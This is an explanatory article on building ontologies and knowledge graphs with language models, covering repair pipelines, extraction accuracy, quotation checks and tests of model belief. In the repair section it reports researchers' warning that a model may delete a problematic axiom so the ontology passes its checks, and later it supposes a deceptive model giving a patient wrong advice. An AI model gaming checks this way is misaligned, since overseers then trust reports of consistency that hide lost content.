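When a reasoner finds a contradiction, another tool computes a justification for it. The pipeline gives the model this justification and the surrounding axioms, and the model proposes a repair. The reasoners then run again, for up to 25 rounds.

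Fathallah and colleagues tried the pipeline on wine, cheminformatics (the handling of chemical data), environmental microbiology and sewer networks. They used GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2, all older than the leading models of late 2026. They ran each model once on each subject, producing 16 ontologies. Before the checks, 14 of the drafts had syntax errors and 7 contained contradictions. OOPS! found mistakes it rates as critical in 14 drafts, according to the results table, although the text gives 13.

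After the repairs, the tools found none of these problems in any of the 16. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the repairs continue until the same tools stop reporting errors or the rounds run out. Fathallah and colleagues also warn that a model may remove a problematic axiom instead of fixing it, so an ontology can become consistent by losing content.

They then compared the repaired ontologies with ones that experts had written:

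| Subject | Classes, experts | Classes, models | Levels of hierarchy, experts | Levels of hierarchy, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 138 | 51–267 | 3 | 1–3 |
| Cheminformatics | 349 | 32–163 | 5 | 1–3 |
| Environmental microbiology | 8,892 | 92–342 | 27 | 1–3 |
| Sewer networks | 115 | 110–141 | 4 | 2–4 |

For the two small subjects, some models produced ontologies nearly as large as the experts'. In microbiology, no model produced more than 4% as many classes as the experts, and none went deeper than three levels. Fathallah and colleagues see this as a general limit of language models, because it held for four quite different ones. But the pipeline's prompts also set targets for size and depth, and the example they quote specifies "three levels of subclassing", so the prompt may explain part of the limit. The comparison is also unequal because the experts drew on large existing vocabularies,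 while the models had a paragraph of description and a few fragments.

Ontologies of similar size can differ in content, so the researchers also converted each class and relation into a list of numbers that reflects the meaning of its label and comment, and looked for the closest match in the experts' ontology. They report that most similarities fell between 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. For sewer networks, however, between 40% and 65% of each model's classes and relations scored below 0.5. Even scores between 0.5 and 0.8 are hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated ontologies would score.

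### Errors that a consistency check misses

GPT-4o's wine ontology contains 80 relations between things, and the model declared 72 of them symmetric and 72 reflexive. A symmetric relation always holds in both directions, and a reflexive relation links everything to itself. The experts' ontology had one symmetric relation and no reflexive ones. Fathallah and colleagues suspect that the model applied both labels without considering each relation separately.

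If someone did this to "takes" in P's ontology, a reasoner would conclude that P's tablets take P and that everything takes itself. Since the domain axiom makes whatever takes something a patient, the reasoner would also conclude that everything is a patient, including Ward 7. These conclusions produce a contradiction only if another axiom rules one of them out, and the wine ontology passed its consistency check.

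P's six statements contain no axiom that excludes anything, and adding more statements of the same kinds would never produce a contradiction. An ontology with few exclusions will usually pass the check, whatever else is wrong with it. Language models seem to be weak at the axioms the check needs. *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (Mishra, Meena and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models predict subclasses much better than disjointness (that two classes share no members), domains or ranges.

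### The LLMs4OL challenge

Mishra and colleagues wrote their paper for LLMs4OL, an annual competition in ontology learning with language models. According to *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025), 14 teams entered the first edition in 2024 and eight reached the final leaderboard. The *LLMs4OL 2025 Overview* reports that the strongest entries in the second edition combined commercial language models with fine-tuning and with numerical representations of words adapted to the subject area.

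The third edition ends with a workshop in Bari in late October 2026, and some teams have already published their results. Its three main tasks are to build an ontology from raw text, extend an existing one, and learn hierarchies that carry over to other subjects. A sample answer for the first task includes the triples "digital signal, is-a, signal" and "digital signal, disjoint with, analogue signal".

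Mishra and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, and showed it the training examples most similar to each new text. The main score, graph similarity, averages how closely the triples, the neighbours of each term and the hierarchy match those in the correct ontology. When building from text, their system scored 0.54 out of 1 if the wording had to match exactly and 0.74 if a similar meaning was enough. Lisena, Plu and colleagues (2026), in *LettRAGraph at LLMs4OL 2026 task flagship*, kept only the triples that two different prompts both produced, and scored 0.36 and 0.52 on the official test set. The two teams may not have scored the same documents, so the gap between their results means little. A person would still have to correct much of what either system produced.

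The system scored higher at extending an ontology, with 0.85 for exact wording and 0.87 for meaning. Here it receives a list of permitted terms and types along with the partial ontology. Mishra and colleagues also added a simple rule that assigns a term to a type if the two occur close together in a sentence. They did not test the parts separately, so nobody can tell how much of the score came from the language model.

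They describe a final filter that keeps a triple if either its subject or its object is on the list. An invented term can therefore get through when it is paired with a permitted one, although they say the filter keeps invented terms out.

The system scored zero in both tasks on relations outside the hierarchy. The prompt allowed only six relations, such as "is-a", "part of" and "disjoint with", because relations of this kind dominated the training data. Given the leaflet about aspirin, such a system could produce "aspirin, is-a, NSAID" but could not express that a person takes a drug or that a drug raises a risk. It would produce only one of the two axioms that P's case needs, and a reader who saw only that triple might not realise that the warning was missing.

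A larger model may not solve these problems. In *OntoLearner*, Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models and 22 retrieval models, which search for the best match instead of writing an answer. They found that failures grew with ontology complexity and did not depend on model size. They attribute this to a mismatch between how models encode knowledge and how ontologies organise it.

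### Do models use the classes they name?

Competitions of this kind score only the output. A model that correctly answers "Amsterdam is a city" may have something inside it that works like a class label, or it may have produced the word "city" from many associations with Amsterdam. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, tried to distinguish these two possibilities in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

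They used two basic tasks. In one, the model names the class of a particular thing, such as Amsterdam. In the other, it names a broader class for a given class. The researchers asked about 1,099 things and 1,113 classes from Wikidata and two other public sources. The models answered 89% to 95% of the questions correctly, and the researchers continued only with questions that the model had got right.

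The experiment then swaps part of the model's internal state. The model processes a text about Australia, and the researchers copy a selected part of the resulting numbers into the same place while the model processes a text about Amsterdam. If that part works like a class label, two things should happen:

- Asked what Amsterdam is an instance of, the model should now answer "country".
- Asked which country Amsterdam belongs to, it should still answer "Netherlands".

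The researchers used training to find the part to swap. The most successful methods looked for a pattern spread across many of the model's numbers. They worked best when they swapped that pattern in four neighbouring layers, which are successive stages of the model's computation. For particular things, the best setting changed the class as intended in about 58% of cases and preserved the other facts in about 76%, an average of 66.7%. For broader classes, the figures were 54% and 59%, an average of 56.5%.

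If the researchers had swapped nothing, every other fact would have survived and almost no class would have changed, giving an average of about 0.5. The best averages are only modestly higher, although they come from partly meeting both conditions. The swaps worked better for classes with regular features, such as airports and currencies, than for broad ones such as food.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' class information affects their answers, but that nobody has yet separated it cleanly from everything else the models associate with a thing. They leave open whether the information is tangled with those other associations or the search methods are too crude to separate them. The study tested only short answers from small models, and a model that writes a whole ontology in many steps could work differently.

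### Inspecting a model with its own ontology

One shortcut is to let a language model write the *schema*, the classes and relations that an inspector will use, and then check the model's answers against it. This takes little work, but the inspector and the model may share the same errors. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that aspirin is not an NSAID. It writes an ontology that omits the axiom that aspirin is an NSAID, and later tells P that the leaflet's warning doesn't apply. The answer agrees with the ontology, so the check passes. This shows that the model is consistent with itself, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't show whether aspirin puts P at risk of bleeding.

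Gaps are harder to notice than errors. An inspector whose schema has only "is-a" and "part of" cannot record an answer about drug interactions, let alone find a mistake in it. In the NeOn-GPT pipeline, the model also writes the competency questions, which help determine what the ontology has to cover. If those questions omit drug combinations, the finished ontology can answer all of them and still be useless for P.

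Checking answers against the ontology is still useful despite this circularity. If an answer contradicts the ontology, at least one of them is wrong, no matter who wrote them. A person can also review a few hundred axioms once, using the NHS page and the drug label, and then use them to check thousands of answers. The reviewer has to add missing axioms as well as correct wrong ones, because someone who reads only what is there will miss the absent axiom about aspirin. A second language model is less useful as a reviewer than it seems, since models that learned from much the same text can make the same mistakes.

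Even a carefully reviewed ontology describes its subject, not the inside of the model that drafted it. Zhang and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that the model looks up "aspirin" using a hierarchy like the one it wrote. The simplest protection against circularity is for people who will depend on the answers to write the competency questions before they see any draft.

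## Information extraction: turning text into facts with a source

Once an ontology has classes and relations, somebody has to fill a knowledge base with facts that use them. Leaflets, guidelines and reports already contain many of these facts, and an extraction program can convert their text into triples, ideally linking each triple to its source passage.

### The leaflet in five steps

Suppose the leaflet reads: "Aspirin is an NSAID. These drugs raise the risk of bleeding in patients who take warfarin." The classic way to extract facts from it is a pipeline, in which each program works on the output of the one before. *KEA Explain* (2025), a method for detecting statements a language model has invented, builds its knowledge graphs in such stages. It finds names, works out what phrases such as "these drugs" refer to, identifies relations, and links the names to entries in Wikidata. Anyone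 who builds a graph from several documents also has to merge duplicates.

| Step | Correct result | Typical error | Where a person can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find names | "Aspirin", "NSAID", "bleeding", "warfarin" | The program misses the abbreviation "NSAID" | Highlights on the text |
| Resolve references | "These drugs" means NSAIDs | The program takes "these drugs" to mean aspirin alone | The list of expressions grouped as one thing |
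| Link names to entries | "Warfarin" leads to the medicine | "Warfarin" leads to the rat poison made from the same substance | The description of the linked entry |
| Classify relations | NSAIDs raise the bleeding risk of patients on warfarin | "NSAID, causes, bleeding", without the condition | The triple next to its sentence |
| Merge duplicates | "Aspirin" and another leaflet's "acetylsalicylic acid" share one entry | The two names keep separate entries | A search for both names |

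If the program takes "these drugs" to mean aspirin alone, the fact it extracts is true, but a patient who takes ibuprofen with warfarin gets no warning. The condition about warfarin is easy to lose because the sentence connects three things, while a triple links only two. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) warns that language models, too, may oversimplify conditional statements in scientific texts. One solution is to create an entry for the interaction and link it to NSAIDs, warfarin and bleeding with separate triples.

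Failing to merge different names for the same thing causes errors later. If P's record contains "acetylsalicylic acid" and the ontology contains only "aspirin", the reasoner misses P. *Less is More* (2025) argues that when a system answers questions by searching a knowledge graph, a graph built without merging has no links between documents, so searching it is no better than searching separate passages.

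Errors also accumulate, which *LEC-KG* (2026) lists as a weakness of pipelines. If each of the five steps handles 95% of facts correctly and the errors are independent, only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the facts come out correct. But every step produces output that a person can read, so an editor who finds a wrong triple can trace it to the step that caused it.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a longer text states 100 facts. A program extracts 80 triples, and 60 of them are right.

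- **Precision** is the share of extracted triples that are right: 60/80 = 0.75.
- **Recall** is the share of the text's facts that the program extracted: 60/100 = 0.60.
- **F1** combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 0.90/1.35 ≈ 0.67.

F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. A program with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.55. But F1 doesn't show which of the two is lower. It is 0.67 whether precision is 0.75 and recall 0.60 or the other way round. The difference matters to a hospital, because lower recall means more missed drug interactions and lower precision means more needless warnings.

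Recall is also harder to measure. A person can estimate precision by checking a sample of the triples, but to measure recall, somebody has to read the text and list every fact in it. A triple counts as right whenever the text states it, so a program that extracts "aspirin, is a, antibiotic" from a mistaken leaflet is not penalized.

### Training examples from an existing knowledge base

A program that classifies relations needs thousands of sentences labelled with the relation they express. *Distant supervision* produces the labels automatically from facts already in a knowledge base. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014), in *Knowledge Vault*, describe how they did this at Google:

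- Take pairs that the knowledge base links by a relation, such as Barack and Michelle Obama for "married to".
- Find sentences that mention both members of a pair.
- Collect the wording and grammar that connect the two names.
- Search for further sentences with the same patterns, and train a classifier on the results.

False labels typically come from sentences that mention both names without stating the relation. "Barack and Michelle Obama visited Chicago" becomes an example of "married to". If the knowledge base contains "aspirin, treats, headache", then "Some patients had a headache after taking aspirin" becomes an example of "treats". A classifier trained on enough examples like the aspirin one would list side effects as uses.

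The classifier also needs examples of false triples. Dong and colleagues could not treat everything missing from Freebase, the public knowledge base they used, as false, because 71% of the people in it had no recorded place of birth. They adopted a compromise that they call the *local closed-world assumption*. For a candidate triple (s, p, o), let O(s, p) be the set of objects that Freebase lists for subject s and relation p:

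- If o is in O(s, p), the triple counts as true.
- If O(s, p) has members but o is not one of them, the triple counts as false.
- If O(s, p) is empty, the triple is left out.

The rule works well for birthplaces, since each person has one, but badly for film casts. Freebase often listed about five actors from a cast of ten to twenty, and the rule labels the others as false.

### Extraction without a fixed schema

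A trained classifier can only output the relations in its training data. *Open extraction* instead takes the relation from the sentence. It might produce "these drugs, raise the risk of bleeding in, patients who take warfarin" from the leaflet, even if nobody had planned a relation for drug interactions.

The drawback of open extraction is that one fact appears in many forms. Dong and colleagues give the example of "Barack Obama, was born in, Honolulu" and "Obama, place of birth, Honolulu". A person can see that these are the same, but a reasoner needs an axiom connecting the two relations and a link between the two names. P's rule depends on the relation "takes", so it would not apply to the triple "P, is on, warfarin". Open extraction is therefore more useful to a person searching a large collection than to a reasoner.

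### NELL and Knowledge Vault

Before large language models, two projects tried to extract facts from the whole web. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes NELL, a system that started with an ontology of 123 classes and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL searched web text for patterns around these examples, used the patterns to find new facts, and used the accepted facts to learn more patterns. After 67 days it had accepted 242,453 facts, 95% of which assigned a thing to a class.

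Human judges checked 100 facts from each third of NELL's run. Precision fell from 90% to 71% and then to 57%. Part of the decline occurred because easy facts came first, but NELL also learned from its own errors. It had correctly accepted "cookies" as baked goods. From web pages about browser settings, it then learned that phrases followed by "are enabled in" name baked goods, and it used this pattern to propose "persistent cookies" as a baked good. A second component, which classified phrases by their form, also accepted the phrase because it ended in "cookies". Both components had learned from the same list of baked goods. NELL never withdrew an accepted fact, so the error stayed available as a training example.

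NELL's confidence scores made the problem worse. A fact found by c accepted text patterns received the score 1 − 0.5ᶜ. Four patterns therefore gave 0.94, above the 0.9 needed for acceptance without other support. The formula treated the patterns as independent evidence, even if all four came from one early mistake. However, NELL kept a summary of the evidence for each fact, which a person could use to trace an error.

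NELL ran for years, and people occasionally corrected its patterns and facts. According to the survey *Machine Knowledge* (2020), it learned more than 100 million statements with confidence weights. The snapshot used in *A Probabilistic Generative Grammar for Semantic Parsing* (2016) held only 2.2 million accepted facts after 905 rounds.

Knowledge Vault was larger and was designed to replace rough scores with calibrated probabilities. Probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the triples are true, so about 90% of the triples given 0.9 should be true. Google's programs extracted 1.6 billion candidate triples from text, tables, page layouts and annotations. A classifier combined the extractors' scores, the number of sources and a *prior*, which is an estimate of how plausible a triple is given what Freebase already contained. For instance, if Freebase listed two people as parents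 of the same child, they were likely to be married. Triples with known labels were then used to convert the resulting scores into probabilities. About 271 million triples reached 0.9 or more, and a third of them were new to Freebase.

One of the triples stated that the ice hockey player Barry Richter attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Two web pages indirectly suggested this, and the extractors gave it a confidence of 0.14. Freebase recorded that Richter was born and raised in Madison, which raised the probability to 0.61. A reader who checked only the web pages would therefore miss the evidence that mattered most.

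The labels behind the calibration also came from Freebase, through the local closed-world assumption. To see how much this mattered, Dong and colleagues asked people to judge about 10,000 triples. They measured how often each method ranked a true triple above a false one:

| Method | Labels from Freebase | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.943 | 0.843 |
| Extractors alone | 0.872 | 0.852 |
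| Both | 0.959 | 0.869 |

The prior seemed much better than the extractors when scored against Freebase's labels, but was slightly worse when scored against human labels. This is probably because Freebase had supplied both the prior and the answers used to score it in the first test. The calibration may also partly reflect agreement with Freebase rather than truth.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues write in *Introducing GPTKB to the Semantic Web* that NELL and ReVerb, an open extraction system, did not match the success of Wikidata, which people maintain, or of knowledge bases compiled from structured data. In *Mining the Mind*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) put NELL at 12 million statements, ReVerb at 15 million and Wikidata at 1.62 billion. They compare these figures with 100 million statements that researchers obtained from a language model's memory, without any source text.

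### Language models as extractors

A language model can replace most of the pipeline with one request that contains the text, the permitted relations and the desired format. It needs no labelled sentences, and the user can add a relation by editing the prompt. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) first used rules to find the statements of fact in criminal court opinions, but the rules could not cover every form and combination of words that courts use. It then used Gemini Flash 2.0 with a prompt that described the markers around such passages. The same approach can convert a model's own answer into triples for checking. But without the pipeline's intermediate outputs, a user who finds a wrong triple can no longer tell whether the model misread a name or a reference.

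Where labelled examples exist, small trained systems can still do better. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model small enough for an ordinary computer, and compared it with two large commercial models on seven general benchmarks. The table shows F1 on three of them and the average of all seven:

| Model | CoNLL04 (5 relations) | TACRED (41) | REBEL (268) | Average of seven |
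|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no examples | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The comparison favours the trained model, which learned the benchmarks' labelling conventions from up to 200,000 examples. The large models were given only a list of labels, and any answer counted as wrong unless it exactly matched the expected label. GPT-5.4 also ran at its default setting, without step-by-step reasoning. Christou and Tsoumakas attribute the result to training on the task and do not claim that small models are inherently stronger. RoBERTa, an older type of classifier, also beat both large models after training. The test is narrower than extraction from a leaflet because the model is given the two names and only has to identify the relation between them.

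Relations that span several sentences are harder to extract. *GLiDRE* (2025) describes extraction from whole documents without training examples as largely unexplored. In its tests, the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large scored about 18 out of 100. GLiDRE, a small model built for the task, needs less than a twentieth of the computing to run. Mistral Large dates from 2024, so newer models may do much better. For now, a hospital with thousands of labelled sentences has good reason to train a small model, while one that needs to extract a new relation quickly will probably start with a large one.

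### Facts that the text does not contain

Classic extractors misread text, but a language model can also add facts from its training data. Suppose a model processes the US warfarin label, which lists aspirin under "antiplatelet agents", and produces "aspirin, is a, NSAID" with the label as its source. The triple is true and lets the reasoner correctly warn P, but the cited source is wrong, because a pharmacist who looks up the label won't find that classification there. If the added fact were false, it would still appear to come from an official document.

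*TRIAGE* (2026) separates three questions about an extracted triple: whether the text supports it, whether it fits the ontology's relations and types, and whether it contradicts anything else. The text doesn't support the NSAID triple, but the triple fits the ontology and contradicts nothing else, so a reasoner can't detect the problem.

How often memory interferes with extraction is uncertain, and the closest measurements come from other tasks. *MemoReason* (2026) tested how well models reason about a document after familiar names are replaced with invented ones. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced names rose to half, then partly recovered when all the names were replaced. The fall suggests that models do better with names they know. The partial recovery suggests that mixed documents pose a second difficulty, because the text contradicts what the model remembers about the remaining familiar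 names.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found a smaller effect in the reverse of extraction, where models write sentences from triples. Texts from false triples scored 0.05 points lower than texts from true ones, on a scale from 1 to 5, when the language model Kimi K3 judged them. The size of the effect depended on the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was three to four times as large, but still at most 0.2 points.

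As with a chatbot and its record, a builder can test an extractor by changing the text. They can delete the leaflet's first sentence or replace "NSAID" with "antibiotic". Both tests are worth running because a model that copies a false statement faithfully might still add true ones that aren't in the text.

### What an exact quotation proves

The usual remedy is to require an exact quotation for every triple, which an ordinary program can look up in the source. The prompt in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) even forbids the model to correct grammatical errors in the passages it copies. *What Are the Facts?* reports that Gemini occasionally invented text, particularly around special characters and rare legal terms, and that aligning its output with the original court opinion removed these inventions.

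A model could identify the passage that supports a fact by copying it or by giving its position as character numbers. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026) notes that differences in spacing, punctuation and counting easily make such numbers wrong. Copied text can be ambiguous, because a phrase may occur more than once. The system in that paper has the model copy the evidence, aligns the copy with the original, and marks the passage with a unique identifier that later steps can use.

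A successful match proves that the quoted words are in the source, but they may not support the triple. For the US label, the model could quote the line that lists aspirin as an antiplatelet agent. That quotation would pass the check without supporting "aspirin, is a, NSAID".

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often quotations fall short in this way. They put 222 invented clinical questions to 14 models, which answered from four medical guidelines and had to quote evidence for each claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%. Most of the other claims had partial support, and the missing evidence was often available. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share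 of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1%.

Those claims were whole sentences, often with several details, and a single triple should be easier to support. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), which extracts traits of plants and animals, reports that the quotation supported the value in all 100 audited cases. That puts the true rate above roughly 96%, but the author was the only rater and left out four problematic traits. Finding the right passage can also be difficult. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), a Qwen model scored an F1 of 49 to 58 for citing the right documents, depending on the setting, but only 6 to 24 for the exact passages.

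Checking support by hand is slow, so builders often give the job to a second language model. The check depends heavily on whether that model sees the source passage. *ODKE+* (2025) gives the second model both the triple and the passage, and keeps only the triples that model judges the passage to support. *Less is More* asks a model to rate the triple's reliability without the passage. A true fact that the first model recalled from memory would probably pass this check, because the rating model may remember it too. A model that sees the passage can still be wrong, but a person can reread the passage and overrule it.

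A short quotation can also mislead by leaving out context. "Aspirin is an NSAID" is an exact quotation from "It is a mistake to think that aspirin is an NSAID". The checker therefore needs the whole sentence, and sometimes the heading above it.

A quotation also doesn't prove that the model used the passage, since the model may have produced the fact from its training and then found a matching sentence. This matters less for a knowledge base, because a leaflet stating that aspirin is an NSAID is a proper source for that triple, however the model arrived at it.

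Quotations also provide no direct evidence about facts that the program missed. One simple way to look for missed facts is to highlight every quoted passage in the source and read the rest. If only the first sentence of the leaflet is highlighted, the reader can see that the warning about warfarin is missing from the knowledge base.

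## Whether a language model knows a fact

An extraction program needs a source text, but a language model can also state facts from its training without one. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) proposed using this parametric knowledge in place of an extracted knowledge base, so that nobody would have to design a schema, label sentences or maintain a pipeline. The proposal assumes that a model can know a fact, and some standards for that are much stricter than others.

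### Filling in the blank

Petroni and colleagues built a test called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which turns a triple into a sentence with its object missing. For most of the test, a person writes one template per relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", and a program fills in the subject to get "Dante was born in ___". The model ranks about 21,000 single words by how likely each is to fill the gap. The researchers count the model as knowing the fact if the right word comes first.

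The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts from Wikidata in 41 relations. BERT-large, a 2018 model that is tiny by today's standards, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of them, averaged over the relations. A conventional extraction program reached 33.8%, but only because the researchers gave it sentences that state the facts and told it which entity each name referred to. With simple name matching instead, it reached 6.1%. BERT's result was surprising in 2019 because nobody had trained it to answer such questions.

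Some of BERT's correct answers may have required no knowledge of the subject. A program that ignored the subject and always gave the relation's most common object would have scored 22.0%. A subject's name can also make the answer easier to guess. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT's top five answers were all Italian cities, but a reader who had never heard of Conti could guess from his name that he was born in Italy. Rome ranked narrowly ahead of Florence, the correct answer, so LAMA counted the fact as unknown. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists easily guessed names among the later criticisms of the approach.

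The wording of a template could also prevent a model from producing a fact it has learned, because the likely words depend on the sentence. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Obama is a ___ by profession", which is less clear than "Obama worked as a ___" and may get a worse answer. According to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), a more varied set of prompts significantly raised BERT's scores.

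Petroni and colleagues expected this and described their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. They compared it to a knowledge base that stores a relation as "works-For" and returns nothing to a user who asks for "is-working-for". This argument accounts for facts that a bad template hides but not for lucky guesses, so LAMA can also overestimate what a model knows under any stricter standard of knowledge.

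### Four senses of holding a fact

Let p be the statement that aspirin is an NSAID. "The model holds p" can mean at least four things:

| The model... | A test with aspirin |
|---|---|
| asserts p once | It answers "yes" to "Is aspirin an NSAID?" |
| asserts p under every paraphrase | It also answers "yes" to "Do the NSAIDs include acetylsalicylic acid?" |
| accepts what follows from p | It rejects "Aspirin is not an NSAID" and agrees that anyone who takes aspirin takes an NSAID |
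| acts on p | It warns about the combination when a doctor asks it to tidy up P's list of drugs |

A model that answers "yes" to everything passes the first test, and the second one too if all the questions expect a "yes". Testers can also try only a sample of the possible paraphrases. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) instead kept the question the same and put an irrelevant sentence before it. For example, they wrote that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career, then asked which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They compared 30 answers given after such remarks with 30 given without them. On short factual questions, averaged over 16 models, a correct answer was more stable than a wrong one about 82% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The models' stated confidence did no better than chance. Stability is therefore useful evidence that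 an answer is right, but a model that has learned a common error can repeat it just as consistently.

The third and fourth tests are harder to interpret because they usually involve other knowledge. A model that gives no warning about P may know that aspirin is an NSAID but lack the rule about warfarin. A model that does give the warning may simply have memorized the advice not to combine aspirin with warfarin, without using the class. To rule this out, a tester can invent a drug X, give the model a leaflet that forbids NSAIDs with X, and ask it to review a patient who takes X and aspirin. The model can't have memorized advice about X, so it needs p to give the right warning.

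### The reversal curse

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether language models can do the same. They invented celebrities, so that the models could not have read about them before, and trained GPT-3 further on short statements about them. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and the description in the same order. The largest version of GPT-3 gave these shares of correct answers:

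| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of...") | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first ("The composer of... is Uriah Hawthorne") | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers reversed the name-first facts, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and training on other facts in both orders didn't help. But a model can easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so the weakness lies in what it learns from statements during training.

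Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named a parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer, in 79% of cases. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it named the child in only 33%, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. They call this result tentative because they don't know what GPT-4's training text contained, but they suspect that the celebrity's name usually came first. GPTKB, a knowledge base that researchers compiled by questioning a model, similarly lists some marriages for only one of the spouses.

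The usual form of training probably explains much of this. Learning to predict the next word trains a model to get from the name to the description, but not from the description to the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored 0%, and a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact. This greatly improved the answers to reversed questions. They argue that more text alone will not solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of words.

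Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list incomplete logical generalisation among the failures that persist in current models, but they cite the 2023 experiments and measure nothing new. GPT-4's 33% is a poor guide to how models of late 2026 perform. A model that writes out its reasoning may also avoid the problem by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother.

The reversal curse is unlikely to affect aspirin. Aspirin is one of many NSAIDs, so the reverse of "Aspirin is an NSAID" is the question "Which drugs are NSAIDs?", and many texts answer it with a list that includes aspirin. A new NSAID is at greater risk if the training text mentions it only a few times, always before its class. A model could classify that drug correctly and still leave it out when a pharmacist asks for all the NSAIDs.

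### Four conditions for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that answers alone can settle what a model believes. Researchers can pay people for accurate forecasts to get their honest opinion, but a model can't receive money and may not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can see and change every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal pattern that marks statements as true or false, and count it as belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions:

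- Accuracy: on settled questions that the model should be able to answer, the pattern mostly marks true statements as true.
- Coherence: it gives the same verdict on two wordings of one statement, opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, and fitting verdicts on combinations such as "A and B".
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way for drugs as for cities.
- Use: the model relies on it, as on a belief, when producing output.

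Accuracy alone is too weak a test. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a method that had found apparently accurate patterns on simple facts, but accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone is also too weak, because a pattern for "most people in the West believe this" could pass the same checks as a pattern for "this is true". Use is the hardest to test, because an honest model and a deceptive one could share the belief that aspirin is an NSAID and still give P opposite advice. The tester therefore also has to know what the model is trying to do.

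### What experiments in 2026 found

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) again studied models' behaviour. They reasoned that if a model has a single opinion about a case, one number should predict its answers to many different questions about it. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, which player is the werewolf in a party game, and how social science experiments turned out. Each case came with 16 questions asking for a probability, a decision or a bet.

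From some of the answers, Smolin and Wilder inferred a degree of belief z between 0 and 1. They then predicted each yes-or-no answer with the formula

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)). A higher z always makes "yes" more likely, while α and β fix how much belief a particular question requires and how sharply the answer switches. For the strongest models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Weak models did much worse, and they often needed more confidence to say "yes" when the same decision took the form of a bet. In the best models, the answer to one direct question about the probability was over 90% as useful for prediction as all the other answers together.

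Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models. But the prompts supplied the details of each case, so the experiment tested whether a model forms a consistent opinion, not whether it remembers a fact. The opinion can also vary between conversations, so two doctors who ask the same model about P could get different answers. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning.

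Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found more mixed results. They had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. From a model's choices on 400 such problems, they estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute, then predicted its choices on 100 new ones. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time. When they asked the model which attribute had mattered most, its reply matched the attribute that the estimated weights indicated in only 61.0% of cases.

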